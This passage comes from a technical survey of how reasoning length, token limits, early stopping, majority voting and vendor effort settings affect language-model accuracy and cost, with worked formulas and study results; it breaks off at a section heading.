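| Hard token limit | Model, question and all text before the limit | Whether the model gives an answer at all |
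| Early stopping | Model, question and the chain so far | The model has to answer from an unfinished chain |
| Forced continuation | Model, question and the chain up to its natural end | The added words may suggest a mistake |
| Deleting steps | Model, question and the other steps | The text may no longer make sense |
| Training for length | The question | The model itself |

If accuracy falls, the chain may have become too short for the problem, or the intervention may have disrupted the model in some other way.

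### Prompts that ask for shorter answers

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on five models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model. They used 500 questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps, as the word limits in the GPT-5.2 tests did. Others asked for Chinese, bullet points or bad grammar. These are some of GPT-4o's results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

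| Prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 42% | 10 |
| Only bullet points | 75% | 185 |
| No proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Abbreviated words | 74% | 275 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 |

Dropping proper grammar from the chain of thought removed two thirds of the tokens and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that almost all the prompts lay on a single curve of accuracy against length, and concluded that length matters far more than style. The curve is only approximate. Abbreviating words was almost five points less accurate than dropping grammar and used 45% more tokens, probably because unusual spellings split into more tokens.

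### A threshold for each question

The team then proposed that each question i has a threshold τᵢ, which they call its token complexity. Under this proposal, a model answers the question correctly only if its chain has at least τᵢ tokens, and any chain that long is enough, whatever its style. On one MATH-500 question, for example, 29 of the 31 prompts fit a threshold of about 53 tokens, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering correctly above it and incorrectly below it.

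For each model and question, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These thresholds classified 90 to 97% of answers correctly, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures overstate the evidence, because the researchers scored each threshold on the same answers used to choose it. If a model got a question right with 28 of the 31 prompts and length made no difference, a threshold of zero would still classify 90% of the answers correctly. The fit was best on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where many questions must be like this.

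If the thresholds are real, they explain why accuracy on a whole benchmark rises gradually, because different questions switch from wrong to right at different lengths. When every chain has L tokens, accuracy is the share of questions with a threshold of at most L. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, nine with thresholds of 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 130, 210, 340 and 550 tokens and one that the model never solves. Accuracy is then 30% at 30 tokens, 60% at 130 and 90% at 550. With hundreds of questions, the separate jumps blur into a smooth curve. The curve would also be smooth if each question improved gradually, so overall accuracy can't be used to tell whether individual questions have thresholds.

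### The best accuracy for a given average length

A model that knew every threshold could do much better than by writing the same amount each time. It would write exactly τᵢ tokens on the questions with the lowest thresholds and nothing on the rest. For n questions and a target accuracy α, the least average length is

T*(α) = (1/n) × the sum of the αn smallest thresholds.

In the example with ten questions, this gives:

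| Target accuracy | Tokens per question, same length for all | Average tokens, best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 130 | 32 |
| 80% | 340 | 87 |
| 90% | 550 | 142 |

The last ten percentage points take more than a third of the tokens, because the remaining question has the highest threshold.

The actual prompts fell far short of this bound. On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o could in theory reach its highest accuracy with an average of 121 tokens, but it used 415 when asked to be concise. Across all models and benchmarks, asking for concise answers shortened them by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, while the bound allowed a factor of 2.6 to 11.

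Lee and colleagues don't expect any prompt to reach the bound, since the model would have to identify each question's threshold and match it exactly. GPT-4o's answers were already longer on questions with higher thresholds, with a rank correlation of 0.54 when it ignored grammar. Asking it to estimate the necessary number of tokens first didn't strengthen this correlation, and accuracy was slightly lower. Adding a perfect checker helped much more and came close to the bound. The model first answered without a chain, and reasoned only if the checker rejected that answer. Few users, however, have a checker with access to the right answers.

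### Hard token limits

A hard limit stops the text without letting the model plan a shorter answer, which a prompt allows. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) compared two Microsoft models of the same size on 14 simple tasks, such as adding, sorting or averaging lists of numbers. Phi-4 was right 78.9% of the time and wrote 379 tokens on average. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long chains, was right 72.2% of the time and wrote 6,066 tokens on average. When Phi-4-reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

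Training for long chains doesn't always lower accuracy on such tasks. In a smaller pair of Phi-4 models, the reasoning version scored 70% and the other 55%, though the reasoning version used 11 times as many tokens.

Under the limit, Phi-4-reasoning still wrote 1,013.5 tokens on average. An average that high means at most about 2% of its answers were shorter than half the limit, so the limit must have cut off nearly all of them. Many still counted as right, presumably because the scoring program also searched unfinished text for an answer.

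An example from Srivastava and colleagues shows why such a model fails when its output is cut off. Phi-4 divided 846 by 18 and gave the answer, 47, in 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning also found 47 by long division, but then checked it by multiplication, factoring and estimation, and wrote its final answer only after 1,456 tokens. A limit of 1,024 tokens would have removed the final answer but not the calculation. On longer problems, they report, the model starts by restating the problem and listing methods, and may run out of tokens before it has done the essential work. Nothing in its input indicates that it should be brief, and it has learned to write chains that succeed only if they reach the end.

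Reasoning models lost less accuracy when prompted to answer in minimal tokens than they did under the hard limit. The prompt shortened their output by 38 to 63% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Phi-4-reasoning still wrote about 2,200 tokens, almost six times as many as Phi-4. The steep loss under the hard limit doesn't show that simple arithmetic needs more than 1,024 tokens, because Phi-4 did better with far fewer.

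### Stopping a chain and asking for the answer

Early stopping ends the reasoning at a chosen point and makes the model answer from what it has written, which avoids the problem of the missing answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure accuracy along the chain. Six open models wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut.

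The models averaged 36% accuracy without any reasoning and 72% with complete chains. Most of the gain came from the early steps. Later steps usually left accuracy unchanged, and those that did change it were more likely than early steps to lower it.

For each chain, Guan and colleagues found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. They then calculated the share of tokens written after that point and the accuracy lost by the end:

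| Benchmark | Tokens after the best point | Loss by the end, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12.4 |
| Average | 64% | 9.0 |

On MATH-500, most of the chain was unnecessary but did little harm. The large losses on the other benchmarks are less reliable, because they are measured from the most accurate stopping point, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If a model were right half the time wherever its chain stopped, the best of 23 stopping points, about the number in a typical GPQA chain, would still appear about 24 percentage points more accurate than the last with 16 answers at each. The real bias is smaller, since many chains lead to almost all right or almost all wrong answers. But the average measured loss fell from 11.1 points with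 four answers at each point to 9.0 with 16, and more answers would probably reduce it further.

### How much an ideal stopping rule could save

The same measurements show how much a stopping rule could save if it knew the accuracy at every point in advance. Such a rule is called an oracle. Guan and colleagues compared three kinds:

| Strategy | What the oracle chooses | Tokens needed to match complete chains | Highest accuracy |
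|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | For each question, a complete chain or none | 71% | 73% |
| Fixed budget | For each question, one token limit for all 16 chains | 35% | 76% |
| Early exit | For each chain, its own stopping point | 14% | 81% |

At best, routing saves 29% of the tokens, fixed budgets 65% and early exit 86% without lowering average accuracy. This order follows from the definitions, because fixed budgets can reproduce routing by using only limits of zero or the full length, and early exit can reproduce fixed budgets by giving every chain the same limit.

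Some of these savings arise because an oracle uses no tokens on questions that the model will get wrong anyway, just as the best allocation in the ten-question example skips the question the model never solves. Early exit also benefits most from noise, because it can pick the luckiest stopping point on each chain, while a fixed budget is chosen for 16 chains at once. The 35% figure is therefore more trustworthy than the 14% figure.

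A real rule has to decide without knowing which answers are right. The researchers tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of the corresponding oracle. One of them, ThinkBrake, stops when the marker that ends the reasoning is almost as likely as the most likely other token. The best stopping point is hard to predict even from the question. The share of tokens after it differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two chains by the same model on the same question.

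### Deleting steps to see which were needed

Cutting off the end of a chain doesn't show which earlier steps mattered. *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called effective logical depth. The name comes from logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined as the running time of the nearly shortest programs that produce a result. A number can have a short description but take a long time to compute.

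To calculate effective logical depth, delete one step at a time from a chain and let the model answer again. If ρ(t) is the share of cases in which deleting step t turns a right answer into a wrong one, then

effective logical depth = ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(T),

apart from a constant factor. If a chain has 50 steps and only four of them change the answer when deleted, its depth is 4. The measure can be too low when a chain repeats itself. If it gives a necessary result twice, deleting either copy does no harm, so both count as unnecessary.

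The team first varied how many steps the model could use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to add between 4 and 32 small whole numbers. Without a chain, its accuracy fell from 34% with 4 numbers to 1% with 32. When asked to write each running total, its accuracy fell from 100% to 58%, partly because it left out steps on longer sums. The researchers also showed it the first two or four lines of a correct chain and made it answer immediately. It then almost never got sums of 32 numbers right.

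Wang and colleagues describe this as a plateau, followed by a jump when the chain has as many steps as the task requires. Results for two and four steps are not enough to show where the jump occurs. A model that had seen 31 of the 32 totals would have only one number left to add, so accuracy probably rises before the last step.

In the next experiment, they hid a chosen step and all later ones, then asked the model to continue from the remaining text. For sums of 32 numbers, the model made errors 53% of the time when the hidden part began in the first 15% of the chain, compared with 12% when it began in the last 30%. They conclude that early steps are the most critical. But hiding an early step also hides nearly all the other work, so the result may only show that the model makes more mistakes when it has more left to do.

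Whether a model needs a step also depends on what it is given. In a test on GSM8K, the researchers deleted the first three steps of human-written solutions. When the model was given only the rest of the solution and had to answer with a number that appeared there, it was right at least 97.6% of the time. When it was also given the question and had to solve the problem again, accuracy fell to between 76 and 80%. The first setup, like the experiment that shuffled the sentences of a finished chain, mostly tests whether the answer is still in the text.

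### From forced continuation to training

The best-known experiments that lengthened a chain come from a 2025 project called s1. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait", so that it continued. This method keeps the model and the existing chain the same, but the added word also hints that something may be wrong. Guan and colleagues cite two other 2025 papers that reported lower accuracy with larger reasoning budgets on some tasks. Much of the later work instead trained models to control the length of their own chains.

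Training a model on longer chains can also lower its accuracy. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Lin (2025) found that this happened in some areas of mathematics, and that the best range of lengths differed between areas. They therefore taught a model to reason at three levels of effort, then trained it on its own shortest correct answer to each problem, so hard problems can still have long chains. The resulting 32-billion-parameter models matched QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that had supplied their first training examples.

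### The length at which reinforcement learning settles

Training can change length even if the reward depends only on the answer. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, explain this with a theory called CoT-Space. It treats reasoning as a noisy movement through a continuous space towards a solution, with less noise per step in longer chains. Their upper limit on the expected error has one part that shrinks like 1/L and another that grows like √(L log L), where L is the number of steps. Leaving out the logarithm, this has the form

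a/L + b√L,

which is smallest at L = (2a/b)^(2/3). Harder tasks have a larger a, so doubling a lengthens the best chain by 59%. In the theory, stronger models have a larger b because they are more sensitive to details of the question, and this shortens the best chain.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B settled at longer chains on harder problems, and within each of three model families, stronger models settled at shorter chains. Five reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar lengths for the same model and task, so the final length seems to depend mainly on the model and the task. The theory of Wu and colleagues, in which a task consists of steps that can fail, also predicts that chains get longer with harder problems and shorter with stronger models, but for different reasons, so the results don't distinguish between the theories.

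Gan and colleagues call the final length optimal, but they measured the length of the chains the model writes by default after training. To show that it is optimal, they would have to make the trained model write shorter and longer chains and find that both are less accurate. A reward for correct answers does little to discourage repetition that doesn't reduce accuracy, so training could settle well above the minimum length.

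### Removing waste and cutting too far

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, trained models directly to prefer short chains. They sampled 16 answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always got right. From each of these they took the shortest and the longest answer, so both were correct. For each answer, let p be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives its tokens, and let o = p/(1 − p) be the corresponding odds. Training reduces

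−ln(o_short / (o_short + o_long)),

which makes the short answer more likely relative to the long one. About 800 pairs and 50 training steps were enough.

The table compares this method, called LCPO, with L1-Exact, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model write a requested number of tokens. It gives accuracy and average length for versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Benchmark | Original | LCPO | L1-Exact |
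|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8%, 1,700 | 93.0%, 800 | 92.3%, 3,300 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2%, 4,200 | 91.4%, 2,000 | 89.8%, 3,600 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 88.0%, 7,000 | 86.9%, 3,100 | 69.5%, 3,300 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.5%, 13,400 | 48.8%, 6,900 | 21.0%, 3,400 |

Across six benchmarks, LCPO shortened the chains by 54% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points. At least half of the original text therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. The loss on AIME was larger, but it could be due to chance because the test has only 30 questions.

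LCPO seems to teach a preference for brevity more than a better way to solve problems. In another test, Hong and colleagues trained the model only on questions it always got wrong. Its chains on MATH-500 still became 26% shorter, and accuracy stayed at 92%.

L1-Exact wrote about 3,300 to 3,700 tokens regardless of the benchmark. On GSM8K, that was twice as many as the original model wrote, and accuracy rose by only half a point. On AIME, it was a quarter as many, and accuracy fell by 30 points.

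L1-Exact and LCPO used almost the same number of tokens on the AMC problems, yet LCPO was 17 points more accurate. Their training data differed, so length may not be the only reason. But LCPO lets a model write little on easy questions and more on hard ones, which fits the per-question thresholds. LCPO's result shows that an average of 3,100 tokens is nearly enough for these problems, although L1-Exact's result alone would suggest that 3,300 is too few.

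## One long chain compared with many short ones

A budget of 100,000 tokens is enough for one chain of 100,000 tokens or ten chains of 10,000. Ten chains may give different answers, so this approach needs a rule for choosing among them. The most common rule is a majority vote, also called self-consistency.

### How many chains a majority vote needs

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model writes n independent chains that are each right with probability p, where p is above one half. The vote fails only if the share of right answers, which is p on average, drops to one half or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its expected value, gives

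Pr[the vote is wrong] ≤ e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error level ε and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/ε) / (2(p − ½)²).

For p = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 4.605 and the denominator is 0.02, so 231 chains are enough. The bound is somewhat generous, since about 130 would do. The last column of the table gives the number of chains needed with a perfect checker, which recognizes a correct chain whenever there is one:

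| Chance that one chain is right | Chains for 1% error, majority vote | Chains for 1% error, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 231 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 922 | 6 |
| 0.51 | 23,026 | 7 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough | 7 |
| 0.1 | No number is enough | 44 |

Halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number of votes needed. Reducing the target error a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles it.

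When a single chain is right less than half the time on a question, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting can lower overall accuracy even when a single chain is right more than half the time on average. If a model is right 95% of the time on 40% of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, a single chain is right 65% of the time overall, but a vote among very many chains is right only 40% of the time. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with a suitable mixture of questions, accuracy can switch between rising and falling any number of times as votes are added.

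With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, define Δ as the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, and prove that 2 ln(1/ε)/Δ² chains are enough. With two answers, Δ = 2p − 1 and this is the formula above. A model that is right 30% of the time, and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, therefore needs no more votes than one that is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question.

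### Choosing with a checker

With a perfect checker, n chains fail only if all of them are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of chains needed is therefore

n = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

which stays small near p = ½. Huang and colleagues state the advantage as a number of chains that grows like 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². That is the worst case, in which the right answer is itself rare. On a two-answer question with p = 0.51, Δ is only 0.02, but seven chains are enough.

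A checker for a yes-or-no question has to check the reasoning, because recognizing the right answer directly would mean solving the problem. For programming tasks, a computer can do part of the checking by running each program on a few public examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five models write three programs for each of 100 tasks. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing by the public examples gave a correct submission in 453 cases, but having the same model read the programs and pick one gave only 376. In 61 of the lost cases, the model's choice produced no usable program, and keeping the first available one would have given a correct submission.

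The mathematics problems had no such examples. On these problems, the model's own choice was right in 186 of 292 cases and a majority vote in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12 to 21% less. A model judging its own answers is therefore a much weaker checker than the one assumed in the formula.

### Computation and waiting time

Ten chains of 10,000 tokens cost the same as one chain of 100,000 at a fixed price per token, but they take less arithmetic because each token attends to a shorter text. With a 1,000-token question and the dense model of width 8,000 from the earlier example, the long chain takes about 65% more operations than the ten short ones combined. If there is enough hardware to run the short chains in parallel, the long one also takes about ten times as long to generate.

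A vote that includes every chain can't finish until the slowest chain does. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that most chains for a question end fairly early while a few run much longer, so the wait can far exceed the average time per chain. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that one long chain used its tokens more efficiently, but several chains did better under a time limit. The model s1.1-32B generated only 22.7 tokens per second with a single chain.

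The vote formula also shows when lengthening the chains saves tokens. For a fixed target, the total is proportional to

L / (p − ½)²,

where L is the length of each chain. Doubling L therefore pays only if it widens the gap between p and one half by a factor of more than √2. Suppose chains of 1,000 tokens are right 60% of the time, so that 231 of them use 231,000 tokens. If chains of 2,000 tokens are right 70% of the time, 58 are enough, and the total falls to 116,000. If they are right only 62% of the time, it takes 160 of them and 320,000 tokens. Longer chains have the greatest advantage when short ones do hardly better than guessing.

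### Finding the connected point in a graph

Mirtaheri and colleagues built a task with this property. The model reads a list of a graph's edges and the names of three points, s, t₁ and t₂. The graph has two separate parts with the same shape, and the model has to say which one of the two targets, t₁ or t₂, is in the same part as s. Guessing is right half the time, and a path from s to the correct target proves the answer.

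Their first theorem shows that one chain of polynomial length can solve every case by an ordinary graph search. But if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length cannot stay clearly above 50% accuracy on all large graphs.

The proof starts from the fact that a shallow circuit with random inputs can imitate a chain of constant length. The vote adds one majority gate on top of many such circuits, and fixing the random inputs suitably turns the result into an ordinary TC0 circuit. That circuit could then decide whether any two points s and t in a graph are connected. It would make two copies of the graph, mark s in one copy and t in both, shuffle the names, and pick the t that belongs with s. If s and t are connected, it always picks the t in the same copy as s. Otherwise the two copies look alike, and over many shuffles it picks the wrong copy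 about half the time. Since deciding connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, TC0 would then contain L.

This result covers only chains of constant length. For longer chains, the team used a simplified model in which information about the graph comes only from queries, each of which returns the neighbours of one point. The number of queries represents the chain's length.

Suppose a graph consists of two paths of L randomly named points each, with s and the two targets at the ends. A chain can walk from s to the other end with L − 1 queries. With at most (L − 2)/2 queries, its accuracy is exactly one half, because so few queries always leave a stretch that the chain has not examined on either path. The paths are equally likely to continue straight through that stretch or cross over to each other's ends, and the two cases have opposite answers. On paths of 100 points, 49 queries are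 therefore no better than none, while 99 are enough.

A method that treats all names alike has a one-half chance of being right on every such graph, so no number of votes can help. If two chains covered different halves of a path, combining their results could still solve the problem, but a vote uses only their final answers.

### Graphs with misleading turns

In the two-path graph, the chains that fail are too short to reach the target. In the bridge graph, chains can fail even when they are long enough for the shortest route. This graph has d junctions in a row, and two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l, so the shortest route to the target has length ld. The chain has to start at s and can query only points that have already appeared in it, so nothing distinguishes the short route from the long one until the chain has followed one of them some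 way.

A chain that picks at random takes l queries to reach the next junction if it is lucky and at least 2l if it is not, or at least 1.5l on average. Finishing with noticeably fewer than 1.5ld queries requires good luck at an unusually large share of the junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that for any δ between 0 and 1,

- a chain with (1 + δ) × 2ld queries can succeed with probability at least 1 − e^(−dδ²/2);
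- any chain with at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld queries is right with probability at most ½ + e^(−3dδ²/4).

The number of votes needed with the shorter chains therefore grows exponentially with d. For δ = ¼ and 100 junctions, a chain 2.5 times as long as the shortest route is right at least 95% of the time. Chains 1.125 times as long as the route are at most 0.9 percentage points better than guessing, so reaching 95% accuracy by voting would take thousands of them, while the single chain that reaches it is 2.2 times as long as each of them.

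The team acknowledges that no one has proved that transformers are limited to such queries. A transformer can follow several links in one pass, just as it can combine several moves in the product task on A5, so the exact numbers may not carry over to tokens.

### Trained models on the same graphs

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with short routes of 3 links, long routes of 5 and dead ends of 3. They trained one group of models to write only the shortest path, a second to write the path found by a depth-first search, and a third to write every point the search visited, including those on wrong turns. Each group trained on the same number of tokens. On graphs of depth 5, the models that wrote the full search always produced a valid chain from s to the right target. The models trained on the depth-first path did so 11.16% of the time, and the shortest-path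 models never did.

The shortest-path models had not learned to recognize the right turn. Their success rate at depth d was close to ⅓ × (¼)^(d−1), the probability that a search with random turns follows the shortest path. At depth 5 that is one in 768. At this rate, reaching 95% accuracy would take about 1,770 chains, even if a program checked each path and a coin toss decided the answer when none was valid. When the researchers cut the full-search models' chains at different lengths, one longer chain beat several shorter ones for any total number of tokens.

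They then tested Qwen3-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B on 32 versions of a small bridge graph. They made each model write 4,096 tokens, cut the chains at regular intervals and asked for the answer at each cut. Accuracy stayed near 50% for roughly the first thousand tokens, and voting among up to 64 chains of that length hardly helped. Much of the text in those first thousand tokens only described how the model planned to proceed, so the length at which accuracy starts to rise reflects the models' style as well as the work the graph requires.

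Reinforcement learning also lengthened the chains. The researchers had a path model attempt 500,000 graphs, used a program to select the valid chains, trained the model on them and repeated this. At depth 3, the share of valid chains rose from 21.16% to 92.02% in four rounds, and the chains became longer each round. In some of the early successes, the model took a wrong turn and went back, which never happened in its original training examples, and training on these successes taught it to search.

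### How special these graphs are

The graphs contain nothing that could make a short chain useful. Names are random, both parts have the same shape, and nothing near a junction shows which way to go. Partial progress doesn't make the right answer more likely until the chain reaches the end. On a mathematics problem, by contrast, a short chain may find the answer by a quick method, and wrong answers are often spread over many values. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mixture to depend on the problem, and think that once each chain is long enough, adding more chains is a better use of compute than lengthening them.

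Results on ordinary benchmarks conflict. *L1* (2025) found that one longer chain almost always beat voting among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a model that kept refining its answer beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that with 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were around 22% more accurate than one chain that researchers kept extending by adding "Wait".

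Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the extra tokens contain. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with a series in which the model saw its previous answer and tried again. For the same number of answers, independent ones did better on AIME 2025 and on programming tasks. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, so the longer input did not explain the gap. The later attempts in a series were much shorter and often repeated the earlier solution. The independent answers therefore used more tokens in total, and the result is stronger evidence against repeated attempts than against a single long chain.

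### Voting at every step

Voting among complete chains helps little on a very long task, because hardly any chain is right from beginning to end. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error and errors aren't repaired, a chain of a million steps has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁵ of being entirely right. Voting on each step before starting the next avoids this problem.

Suppose a task has s steps and the whole solution may fail with probability at most ε. It is enough for each step to fail with probability at most ε/s, since s such risks add up to at most ε. Replacing ε by ε/s in the vote formula gives ln(s/ε)/(2(p − ½)²) calls for each step, and therefore

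total calls = s × ln(s/ε) / (2(p − ½)²).

For a fixed p, the total grows like s ln(s/ε). Making the task a thousand times as long adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the logarithm. The calls for one step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, so the waiting time grows in proportion to s.

The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses a more economical vote, which ends as soon as one answer is k votes ahead. With one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

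1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999, a lead of three votes leaves an error of about one in a billion per step. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of an error anywhere in the puzzle is about 0.1%. With the same p, a puzzle with 40 disks and about a trillion moves would need a lead of only five votes for a 95% chance of success.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. This setup solved the 20-disk puzzle without error. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

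The error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, but some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every step. Discarding badly formatted answers made this less common. A formula that uses a single value of p therefore underestimates the chance of error on the hardest steps, although the system still succeeded on all of them.

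Voting costs less when each call covers fewer steps. The vote from a call that covers m steps counts only if all m are right, so the expected cost grows by a factor of about p^(−(m−1)), where p is the probability of getting a single step right. With p = 0.999, the cost is 2.7 times as high for calls of 1,000 steps as for calls of one step, and about 22,000 times as high for calls of 10,000.

The method requires someone to know in advance how to divide the task into steps, and each step must be short enough for the model to decide from the information in its prompt. The right result must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step. That condition fails for the few moves in Checkers Jumping that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time. The Tower of Hanoi test supplied the strategy, so it measured how reliably a model carries out a plan, whereas most mathematics problems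 also require finding the plan.

### Weighting votes by whether an answer recurs

Even when the steps are not known in advance, part of a chain can provide evidence about its answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. An answer that appears both times gets a full vote. If the two answers differ, each gets a fraction of a vote, which was one eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems.

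All five models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones on all four sets of science and mathematics problems. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The difference was smallest for Nemotron2-9B on the same questions, at 45.0% and 37.5%.

This can rescue a vote that the right answer would otherwise lose. Let r_C be the share of right answers that recur and r_W the share of wrong ones. On a two-answer question, pairs that disagree add the same weight to both sides and cancel out. The right answer therefore wins in the long run if p × r_C is greater than (1 − p) × r_W, or

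p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, the threshold falls from 50% to about 25%. The science questions have many possible answers and the rates vary from one to another, so this figure is only an illustration.

Writing the last quarter of each chain again takes 25% more tokens per chain, but the method needs fewer chains. It achieved 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting eventually brings with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and 21 times fewer in the best case. It used more tokens than ordinary voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single chains were already right 90% of the time and voting could raise accuracy only to 97%.

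## What higher effort settings buy in released models

Voting takes many calls to a model, but a user can also change how much a model reasons in a single call through the provider's effort setting. Providers describe what their settings do, and several teams have measured score and cost at each setting of the same model.

### The levels and what they guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer named levels of effort. Anthropic's *Effort* lists those for Claude. These are the levels for some of the three companies' models:

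| Models | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though many models accept only some of them | Depends on the model; medium for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
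| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept the level "none", so its users can't turn reasoning off. Gemini 2.5 had a token budget instead of levels. According to Docker, users could set it to zero, set it as high as 24,576 or 32,768 tokens, or let the model decide. LangChain's *reasoning effort* lists that budget as deprecated from Gemini 3 on.

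An effort level doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines. At any level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as Anthropic warns is the case for Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

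On Claude, the effort setting affects every token the model writes, including its chain of thought and its tool calls. At lower levels, the model makes fewer and shorter tool calls. In a task with many actions, changing the effort level may therefore change what the model does as well as how long it reasons.

Users who need a firm limit have to set one separately on the total output, which includes hidden reasoning. If OpenAI's models reach the limit while still reasoning, the user pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

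Anthropic and OpenAI both bill hidden reasoning as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) applies the output price to reasoning tokens for every provider in the study, including Google. Across the study's runs with reasoning, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Charts of effort usually show accuracy against the logarithm of tokens or cost. On such a chart, equal distances along the horizontal axis multiply the cost by equal factors. A straight line means that

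accuracy = a + b × log₂ C,

where C is the cost and b is the number of points that each doubling adds. Every further point then multiplies the cost by 2^(1/b).

Suppose b is 5, so each doubling of tokens adds 5 points of accuracy. A model that reaches 60% with 1,000 tokens then reaches 70% with 4,000, 80% with 16,000 and 90% with 64,000. Each point takes an average of 300 extra tokens between 60% and 70%, and 4,800 between 80% and 90%. The extra tokens needed for each point rise in proportion to the tokens already used, even though a straight line on this chart can look like steady progress. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the tokens needed per point then rise even faster.

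If the token thresholds that Lee and colleagues proposed for individual questions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of token count would form a straight line. They may not be spread evenly, so the shape of the curve is worth checking for each model and task.

### GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks

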